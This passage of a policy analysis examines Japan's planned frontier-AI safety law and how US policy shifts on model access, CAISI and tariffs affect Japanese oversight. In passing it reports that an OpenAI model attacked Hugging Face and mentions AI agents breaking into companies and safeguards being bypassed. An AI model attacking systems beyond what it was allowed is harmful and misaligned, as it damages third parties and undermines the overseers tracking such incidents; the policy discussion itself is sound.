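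The choice of threshold would matter a great deal to Japanese developers. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model described earlier, sold in Tokyo and Paris, would exceed the European threshold but use less than a fifth of the computation needed to reach the Californian one. With the same training data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations. If Japan adopted that threshold, the law would apply mainly to the largest foreign developers. One member of the working group objected that the computation needed for a given ability will fall over time, and wanted officials to measure abilities as well. J-AISI would be a natural choice for this work, but only if it had enough staff and access to the models.

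California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026 according to the trade agency JETRO, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours under laws that Infobae says are due to apply next year. The Japanese outline lists both periods as references without adopting either. Fifteen days is far too long for a cyberattack still in progress, but engineers often can't find the cause of an incident in three days. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would probably serve officials better than either deadline alone.

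Illinois based its law on California's and New York's and became the first state to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Accounts of the Japanese outline mention no independent audit. J-AISI would have to provide the outside check that private auditors provide in Illinois, unless the government hired contractors to do it.

| Feature of the Japanese outline | Nearest source | Main difference |
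|---|---|---|
| **Only highly capable models** | EU and California | Japan adds a test for domestic use |
| **Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control** | California's definition of catastrophic risk; the EU code of practice | Japan has not set a minimum level of damage |
| **Duty to take safety measures** | EU | Government guidelines would supply the details |
| **Incident reports** | California, New York and Illinois; the EU also requires them | Deadline undecided |
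| **Recommendation, order, then penalty** | Japan's privacy law and its 2024 AI proposal | Applied to frontier AI for the first time |
| **Reach over foreign providers** | EU; Japan's privacy law | Depends on use in Japan |
| **Technical assessment by J-AISI** | UK AISI and the EU's AI Office | Powers undecided |
| **Checks on users of hacking models** | Developers' own restricted releases | A voluntary practice could become a duty |

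The content of the outline's safety duty is closer to the EU's than to California's. California mostly requires a large developer to publish its own safety framework and then follow it, so the company decides much of what it must do. Japan's government would issue guidelines on what counts as adequate safeguards and could order a company to improve them. But the European Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties under the EU Act, while Japan's government would have to ask, recommend and order before it could impose a penalty.

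Japan has used that procedure in its personal information law. Before this year's amendment, the privacy regulator could not impose a monetary sanction directly, and criminal penalties applied only if a company continued a breach after receiving an order, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*. The law also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan when selling to them. The draft therefore follows Japanese law more closely than its references to the EU and California suggest.

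Citing California has some diplomatic value, because Tokyo can say it is asking American companies for things they already do at home. But it offers only limited protection against criticism from Washington, since the US federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

### How large are the penalties?

Nikkei reported that fines could reach ¥100 million, or about $627,000. According to Infobae, the official text contains no figure, only a statement that the government should set the level by reference to other Japanese digital laws.

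The reported maximum penalty fits that instruction. Since 2020, the privacy law has allowed fines of up to ¥100 million for companies that defy the regulator's order and prison terms of up to a year for individuals. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same prison term for the AI amendment, along with penalties for false reports and public naming of companies that disobey. Faisal is the weaker source, and Infobae's account of the outline mentions no prison term, but the match with the privacy law makes the claim plausible.

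Neighboring South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failures such as ignoring a corrective order. The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

The table applies each maximum to an invented American developer with annual sales of $50 billion. For the EU, the calculation is 0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion. The last column shows how long the company would take to earn that amount in sales.

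| | Maximum | What can trigger it | Illustration | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan (reported)** | ¥100 million | Defying an order or a request for a report | $627,000 | Under 7 minutes |
| **California** | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish required documents or follow its own framework, among others | $1 million for one violation | About 10 minutes |
| **South Korea** | 30 million won | Ignoring a corrective order, among others | About $20,000 | About 13 seconds |
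| **EU, general-purpose models** | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaching a duty or refusing access, among others | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

The EU maximum would be about 2,400 times the Japanese one for this company. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and California can count several violations separately, so the real difference could be smaller. A flat ceiling affects small companies much more than large ones. A ¥100 million fine would be a fifth of annual revenue for a Japanese start-up with sales of ¥500 million, but trivial for OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies the government apparently has in mind, according to Jiji Press.

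### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on November 11: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office has withheld from the public the papers by Sakana AI and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

Anthropic asked for the most regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, and it supported clear rules and government supervision limited to developers of the most advanced models. It said the law should require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier call for the US government to base decisions about unsafe releases on a transparent legal process. These requirements would also suit Anthropic, which already has to prepare similar documents for California and the EU and would gain if competitors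 had to do the same.

Google was more cautious, warning against a "rigid approach" and asking Japan not to impose duties that a company must meet before releasing a model. It wanted any incident reports to fit the existing system for reporting cyberattacks, and to cover only cases such as those that had caused actual, serious damage in Japan. It said any safety standards should apply to all companies, whatever their size or nationality, including those that publish their models' weights.

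SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model developer, worried about unequal enforcement. It argued that if the law did not reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan. It also wanted the state to request only necessary information and avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

The November 18 draft accommodates much of this. Officials promised to align the rules with those of other countries, protect confidential information and avoid duplicate procedures. They also wrote that foreign services used to a certain extent in Japan should "naturally" fall under the law. Google got less of what it wanted on incident reports. According to Infobae, providers would have to tell the government about a concrete risk of serious harm as well as harm that had already happened. That seems right for this kind of danger, because a regulator that waited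 for an AI-assisted attack to damage a bank would lose the chance to warn other banks about the method.

Anthropic's most far-reaching proposal was that one model evaluation and one report should be valid in several countries. It also suggested counting reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the new legal duty. Both ideas go beyond matching terms and checklists, because a regulator would have to accept work that a company had done for someone else.

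Incident reports would be a practical place to start. A company could write one account of an incident and send it to regulators in California, the EU and Japan, adding whatever each government needed to know about local victims. A report filed within the 72-hour deadline would also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. Japan could design its form around the foreign ones without negotiating a treaty.

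Shared evaluations would be harder, because an American test might cover hacking thoroughly but miss a safeguard that fails in Japanese. The Network's joint exercise on languages was designed to find this kind of weakness. Japan could accept the foreign results on hacking and ask only for an additional test in Japanese. It would then depend on the foreign tester's competence and candour, and J-AISI would need to see enough of the evidence to judge both, not just a one-page certificate that the model had passed.

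Even if Japan accepts foreign reports, the EU may not accept Japanese ones, since a change to Japanese law cannot oblige it to. Hiroshima reports could supply background, but a government investigating an incident would still need specific answers. Officials have so far promised to keep Japan's rules consistent with foreign ones, but they have not promised to accept foreign reports.

### Too weak, or a threat to investment?

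Japan's privacy law is the best evidence that indirect penalties can be too weak. A company could break the law, stop after receiving a recommendation or order, and keep the profits, according to Jiji Press' *悪質業者に「課徴金」導入* (2026). The cabinet sent the Diet an amendment to fix this in April, and the Diet passed it in July. Once the new provisions take effect, the regulator will be able to order a company to surrender an amount corresponding to what it received for the violation. The government proposed indirect penalties for AI only months after it moved to correct their weakness in the privacy law.

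The comparison isn't exact, because a company that sells personal data illegally has an identifiable profit to surrender, whereas a developer with poor safeguards mainly saves time and testing costs. The privacy surcharge will also be fairly narrow, applying only when the violation affects more than 1,000 people, the harm is significant and the company failed to take reasonable care, among other conditions. Business groups had warned that a wider measure would discourage companies from using data.

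Speed is a bigger concern for frontier AI because an AI agent can attack many systems in the time it takes officials to draft a recommendation, wait for an answer and issue an order. A working group member raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties for threats to public safety. The November 18 draft rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI, and published accounts of the later outline mention no emergency order. Without emergency orders, officials would have to rely on the developer to act quickly or on powers in other laws.

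Opponents of stronger rules can point out that Japan passed a law to promote AI because companies used too little of it. Clifford Chance (2025) linked the original law's light approach to industry's concern that regulation could inhibit innovation. Members of the working group worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. A foreign developer might also delay a product in Japan, or limit its features there, while working out what the guidelines required.

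These costs are probably modest for the companies the government has in mind. KPMG notes that only a few companies may currently meet the revenue and computation thresholds in the American state laws, and those that do already need safety procedures and ways to report incidents. The Japanese rules would add local reporting and perhaps some testing. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for domestic developers just below the frontier, since they have fewer lawyers and don't yet know where the threshold will be. A clear figure and a way to ask whether a model is covered would remove much of that uncertainty.

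The government replies that it wants information more than fines. Akihisa Shiozaki, the vice-minister responsible for AI, said the measures were meant to ensure that the authorities could gather enough information when necessary or urgent, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. He told the broadcaster TBS that the state would ask first and might impose indirect penalties if companies did not respond, Infobae reports. Officials answer critics who worry about investment by saying that the basic policy of promoting AI need not change and that regulating AI development itself would be inappropriate.

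This is a partly convincing answer to the charge of weakness. A large company with Japanese customers would not want a public dispute with the government over a dangerous model, even if the fine were trivial. The legal duty would also help a company's Japanese office persuade headquarters to release documents. But a developer could rationally pay ¥100 million to keep a valuable trade secret or avoid admitting a serious failure. If the government mainly wants information, it could keep the fine for a first refusal low and add a penalty for each day the refusal continues.

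After working out the details with the ruling coalition, the government plans to consult the public and submit the bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session. Until the new powers take effect, a developer that refuses to answer questions under Article 16 faces no penalty.

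## How great is the risk of tying oversight to an unstable US position?

Japan is most exposed where its overseers need access to an American model, or an early warning that one has gone wrong. Britain and the EU can supply test methods and rules, so Japan is less exposed where its overseers need only those. The US government has changed its position on frontier AI several times since January 2025, and different changes would hurt Japan in different ways, so the table separates five risks. The ratings are rough judgements about 2027, and the last column rates the harm that would remain after Japan had used its ties with other partners.

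| Risk | Record so far | Harm to Japan | Best help from another tie | Chance in 2027 | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The US withdraws models** | Happened in June 2026 | Banks lose a defensive tool and J-AISI loses a model to test | Very little; downloadable models are a partial substitute | Moderate | High |
| **CAISI loses its mission or money** | Partly happened | J-AISI's American partner knows less or shares less | UK AISI | High | Low |
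| **Federal rules reverse** | Happened several times | Japanese rules lose their American precedents | The EU AI Act | High | Low to moderate |
| **Washington presses Japan to weaken its rules** | Happened to others; no known demand over Japan's AI bill | The Diet passes weaker duties, or none | Common rules with the EU and US states | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Incident information stops** | CAISI stopped publishing; Japan waited for an explanation in June | Officials warn banks too late | Britain's promise to share information | Moderate to high | High |

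### Withdrawn models

The Commerce Department's June order cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models for up to 18 days. This could happen again, partly because technical evidence seems to have had little effect on the decision, even though CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Japanese officials could study a model closely and still fail to predict what Washington would do about it.

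Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Bessent had also promised Japan access to Mythos in May, so Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama had an influential contact. Japan could lose this valuable contact if Bessent or Katayama changes jobs.

The chance of another withdrawal is only moderate because the June order also hurt American customers and an American company, and the administration has since relied more on agreements with developers. Another withdrawal would do more harm than the one in June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, because a bank that had spent a year building its defences around one model would have much more to replace.

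### A weaker CAISI

CAISI, which the administration now calls CAISSI, has had an unsettled year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the center still had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

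The White House was already involved in running CAISI. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him, CNA reported. In October Trump also made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. J-AISI's memorandum is with CAISI, but any of these officials might now make the decisions about models.

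The center's regular budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. A loan of $10 million spread over two years brings this year's funding to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times the center's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times.

CAISI is still testing frontier models, according to Transformer's sources, and some people argue that moving closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Japan would also lose less than the memorandum might suggest, because Britain is already the better source of public knowledge about frontier models. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found others and kept them secret, but J-AISI cannot learn from those unless someone shares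 them.

### Reversals in federal policy

Federal policy changed again on September 29, when Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes little for now and puts no obligations on them. But the order also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower one, existing laws that use the current definition could cover different products.

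On the same day, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on audits and controls for frontier models. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the commitments. In about 16 months, the same president had renamed CAISI and narrowed its mission, invited companies to give the government early access to models, blocked two models and then unblocked them, and asked the industry to regulate itself.

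The changes matter to Japan because it borrows from American rules. Its draft amendment cites state laws such as California's. But in December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and limit some of their federal funding, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). If the administration or Congress got rid of California's law, Japan could no longer tell American developers that it was asking only for what they already did at home.

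Japan's business guidelines also draw on the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. CSIS notes that the 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity and climate change from that framework. In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a consortium it had launched with about 200 industry partners and shifted the group's focus towards innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). J-AISI has to follow such changes to keep its comparisons between Japanese and American guidance accurate.

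The risk is mostly extra work for officials and lawyers. A Japanese statute stays in force even if the US drops the rule it was modelled on, and the EU offers another precedent for most of the same duties. The EU has also postponed parts of its law, but it announced the new dates in advance.

### Pressure on Japan's own rules

The Trump administration openly opposes many foreign rules for American technology companies. Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026 that the administration was working to "push back against global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. He also promised to defend American companies against stifling foreign regulation. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 project, has survived so far, probably because it is voluntary and American companies take part.

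Washington's main tool against foreign regulation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs if he finds them unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The current representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress in April that he had possible actions "in draft" and named the EU, Australia and South Korea, according to The Korea Times (2026). He said he wanted results more than tariffs, and cited France, which had held off on raising its digital services tax.

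In July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American technology companies and announced an investigation into the billions of dollars it had fined them, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). In September, the Justice Department asked an EU court to let it support X, Elon Musk's social media platform, against a €120 million fine. It argued that the European Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. American officials could raise the same objection to a Japanese law that covers foreign AI providers.

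The American government has paid less attention to Japan's digital rules. The US trade representative's 2026 report on trade barriers lists Japan among the markets with digital barriers, according to the technology lobby CCIA (2026). In an April letter, a coalition organised by the Consumer Choice Center (2026) urged Greer to give priority to discriminatory digital practices in Japan, South Korea, India and China, but governments do not act on many such requests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Japan Trade Agreements and Tariff Negotiations* (2026) says the two governments have generally taken similar approaches to digital trade. Washington does not appear to have objected publicly to the draft AI amendment.

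The US may soon have a convenient way to object in private. On November 25 Greer proposed new tariffs on 14 economies after investigating their excess manufacturing capacity. The rate for Japan would be up to 15%, rising to 20% if American officials are dissatisfied with consultations or existing commitments, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Hearings begin on January 25, 2027, at about the time Japan's government will be preparing its AI bill for the Diet. Although the investigation has nothing to do with AI, negotiators often discuss several disputes together.

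Each additional five percentage points of tariff would cost $50 million a year for every $1 billion of Japanese exports. The reported maximum fine under the AI amendment is about $627,000, so the extra tariff on that $1 billion would equal about 80 maximum fines. Japanese ministers might well give up an enforcement power to avoid that tariff. European support would help them argue that their rules were normal, but it could not protect Japan from the tariff, since the EU faces one itself.

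### Missing incident reports

Overseers need to know quickly when an AI agent breaks into a company or someone defeats a model's safeguards. In June, Japan's financial regulator had to wait for a proper American explanation of whether Fable 5 was dangerous. That same month, CAISI stopped publishing the assessments that would have helped outsiders judge later models. Anthropic has promised quick warnings about serious bypasses only to American officials.

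No public evidence shows that US officials have suppressed a specific warning meant for Japan. Some critics described by ABC News worry that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. That worry is reasonable but speculative. Companies also disclose some serious incidents themselves. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* mentions that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools.

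Public disclosures often come too late or leave out the details that a bank needs to protect itself. Britain promised in October to share information with J-AISI, but it may need a developer's permission to pass on the useful parts. Reports to the EU's AI Office are confidential. Japan's best protection against this risk would be a disclosure duty in its own law, which it does not yet have.

### What the new Congress could change

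Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Trump can still veto their bills. The change is most likely to help CAISI, because both parties already support it. In the summer, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the center a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center should get closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount, and even Kratsios agreed that the center needed more resources.

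A Senate bill from February 2026 could help Japan more directly. It would give CAISI a legal basis and create a coalition with American allies to cooperate on standards and research, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* explains. Its sponsors include Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee. If either bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

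Permanent status would make it harder for an administration to close CAISI, but officials could still ignore its advice. Another draft House bill would go further by having CAISI license independent auditors. Developers would have to hire one but could disregard its recommendations. If the auditors published their findings, J-AISI would have a new source of information outside the executive branch. The draft stalled partly because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats wanted, which suggests that California's law is fairly safe in the next Congress.

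Lawmakers can investigate without the president's signature. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, and from next January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Democrats criticised the administration's campaign against AI rules at home and abroad at the January hearing. But the trade representative has his powers under the 1974 Act, and Congress would have to pass a new law to remove them.

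A Congress more worried about AI could also make it easier for the US government to cut off users in Japan. Lawmakers were already considering a bill to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to technology. If they passed it, the next order to cut off foreign users would have a much stronger legal basis than the one in June. Japan should therefore ask for an exemption for allies in any such bill while lawmakers are still writing it.

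### How one American decision could weaken every tie

Japan's other partners mostly test models from the same few American companies. Even London-based Google DeepMind has an American parent company. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI needs the developers' consent too, and the Network has no models of its own.

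If the Commerce Department again required a licence before any foreign person could use a new model, J-AISI could not test the model without one. UK AISI's foreign staff would also need a licence, unless the department exempted them. The European Commission can demand access to models offered in Europe, but a developer could keep the model off the European market. Members of the Network could discuss how to test the model, but those outside the United States could not run the tests without a licence.

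If Britain, the EU and the Network each had a 10% chance of losing access to a model in a given year, and the causes were unrelated, all three would lose it together in about one year in 1,000. If a single American decision could remove access for all of them, and had a 10% chance of happening in a given year, they would lose it together in about one year in ten. The percentages are invented to show how sharing a supplier increases the risk, in this case a hundredfold.

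Washington has already come close to this outcome. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, which threatened Japan's most useful source of test results outside the United States. It dropped the request in October.

The shared dependence matters less if the US government merely loses interest. If Congress stopped funding CAISI, UK AISI could continue testing with developers' consent, and the Commission would keep its legal powers. Japan's ties with the EU and UK therefore protect it fairly well against US neglect but poorly against a US ban.

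### What could still hold

A legal duty on any provider with users in Japan would still work if CAISI closed or federal policy changed again. A developer that wanted to keep its Japanese customers would have to report serious incidents to the Japanese government, regardless of what it reported to the US government. The law could also cover providers from outside the United States. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) cites a South Korean newspaper that names China's Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies the law might affect. Neither Britain nor the United States could easily get confidential reports from those companies on Japan's behalf.

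The planned test of domestic use would also answer part of the jurisdictional argument that the Justice Department made for X, because the draft would exclude services with no expected users in Japan and no other link to the country. But the duty would not bring back a model that Washington had withdrawn, and an American secrecy order could leave a developer unable to obey both the order and the duty. Japanese officials would at least learn that something had happened if a clause let the developer file a limited report and explain what it could not disclose.

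J-AISI can also keep copies of downloadable models, which developers cannot switch off remotely. Washington could discourage future releases, but it would have trouble recalling files already on Japanese servers. The Network's published methods and UK AISI's Inspect software would also remain available. J-AISI's main constraint is a shortage of skilled people to use these resources.

### Staying closest to Washington

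At a meeting in Washington in October, the Japan-U.S. and U.S.-Japan Business Councils called for interoperable AI governance and closer work between the two countries' safety institutes, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation* (2026). They warned that fragmented rules could stifle "industry-led innovation".

The best argument for this strategy is that only the US can supply what Japan wants most. The models are American, and so are most of the people who learn first when one fails. Bessent's promise to Katayama got Japanese banks access to Mythos within weeks, before any of Japan's other partners had offered anything similar. Japan and the US also both prefer targeted rules to a general AI law, so Japan may not have to change much to cooperate. A good relationship might one day get Japan an exemption from an order like the one in June.

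In June, though, that relationship did not help. Lutnick made no exception for treaty allies, and ministers in Tokyo waited for an explanation like everyone else. Japan's proposed tariff rate is also no better than the EU's, although Japan has no AI fines and the EU has large ones. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) lists 15% for both, the same rates as before the Supreme Court struck down the earlier tariffs in February. The tariffs concern manufacturing, so this is limited evidence, but it gives little reason to expect softer AI rules to bring better treatment.

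The business councils also asked for less deference than this strategy might involve, since they wanted both governments to base their risk management on the Hiroshima AI Process. As commercial groups, they have an interest in light regulation, but their statement is compatible with Japan having its own enforceable rules.

Staying close to Washington costs almost nothing beyond a few more liaison staff. The greater loss is Japan's freedom of action. If Tokyo dropped the penalties from its bill to please Washington, it would give up its best chance of getting information when American cooperation fails.

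### A coalition of middle powers

Japan has started to build more ties with countries other than the US. On April 1, 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI. A summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists cooperation on safety, dual-use (civilian and military) technology and more resilient supply chains. The leaders also asked companies to work together on a wider variety of models, especially multilingual ones, and welcomed a memorandum between the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and Current AI, which funds public-interest AI. The first dialogue, held in Paris on June 19, had one session for governments and another that included companies, according to the ministry.

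The dialogue with India began earlier, with meetings in Mumbai and Bengaluru on April 21 and 22, according to the *1st Japan-India AI Strategic Dialogue* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Officials discussed the whole range of AI technology, joint research and ways for specialists to work in each other's countries, according to News On AIR's *India-Japan hold first Artificial Intelligence Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai* (2026). On July 2 the two prime ministers adopted a joint statement on AI and agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, The Week (2026) reported. In the statement, which the Japanese foreign ministry published, they commit to strengthening each other's resilience and competitiveness in AI and stress the need for diverse, trustworthy suppliers.

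According to a Russian summary on Mail.ru (2026), Kyodo has described these dialogues as an attempt to depend less on the United States and China. The same summary reports that Japan fears further American restrictions on the best models and is making similar contacts with Malaysia. The motive is plausible, but the June order cannot have prompted either dialogue, because Japan had already agreed to the French one and held the first Indian one in April. The dialogues also fit Japan's wider foreign policy. In February, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said Japan valued "multilayered cooperation" with like-minded countries as well as the American alliance, according to The Japan News' *Japan Moves to Strengthen Europe Ties at Munich Security Conference* (2026).

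Countries would have more influence over American developers if they acted together, because the developers could do without one medium-sized market but would find it expensive to lose several at once. A group could demand the same incident reports, share the cost of test facilities and train people to use them. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should also make sure they produced the world's second most capable AI, so that China did not. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) adds that Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

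The main weakness is that none of these partners can supply a replacement for an American frontier model today. Their priorities also differ, since France wants customers for its own developers, while India wants investment and AI that works for poorer countries. Japan's dialogues have produced no announced joint test of a frontier model and no promise to share confidential incident reports. So far they look more like industrial cooperation than oversight, though Japan could add testing to the agenda fairly easily.

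A serious shared testing programme need not be expensive. UK AISI's budget is about ¥13 billion a year, so five countries could fund a programme of that size for ¥2.6 billion each a year. The dialogues alone cost far less. The effect on trade is harder to predict, because Washington might target a group with common rules for American companies with tariffs.

### Domestic models and testing

A Japanese model on Japanese machines would keep running after a US order cutting off access to American models. J-AISI could examine it with its safeguards removed, look at the developer's records and practise testing on it before asking for access to foreign systems. Ministries could use it for sensitive work without sending data abroad. Even a model somewhat behind the best American ones might find many flaws in a bank's software, and it would give Japan a fallback.

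Matching frontier AI models would cost far more than Japan now spends. AI investment in the United States was more than 250 times Japan's in 2025. The Japanese government has budgeted ¥387.3 billion this fiscal year for a foundation model for robots and other machines, but that model would be of little use for judging whether Claude or GPT could hack into a bank. Developers in Japan also rely heavily on American-designed chips, so a domestic model would remove only part of the country's dependence on the United States.

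Testing costs much less than the robot model, whose price could fund an institute with UK AISI's budget for almost 30 years. To match the British figure, Japan would need to make J-AISI's one-off ¥8.8 billion an annual sum and increase it by roughly half. It would also have to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants, and bureaucratic approval for that may be harder to get than the money.

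Good testers could use whatever access Japan gets to closed models before release, whether through Washington, London or a future Japanese law, but they would not give Japan a right to that access. They could start testing downloadable models immediately, without another government's agreement. If Tokyo can fund only one new measure in 2027, a permanent testing budget would probably do more for its oversight than another large model project.
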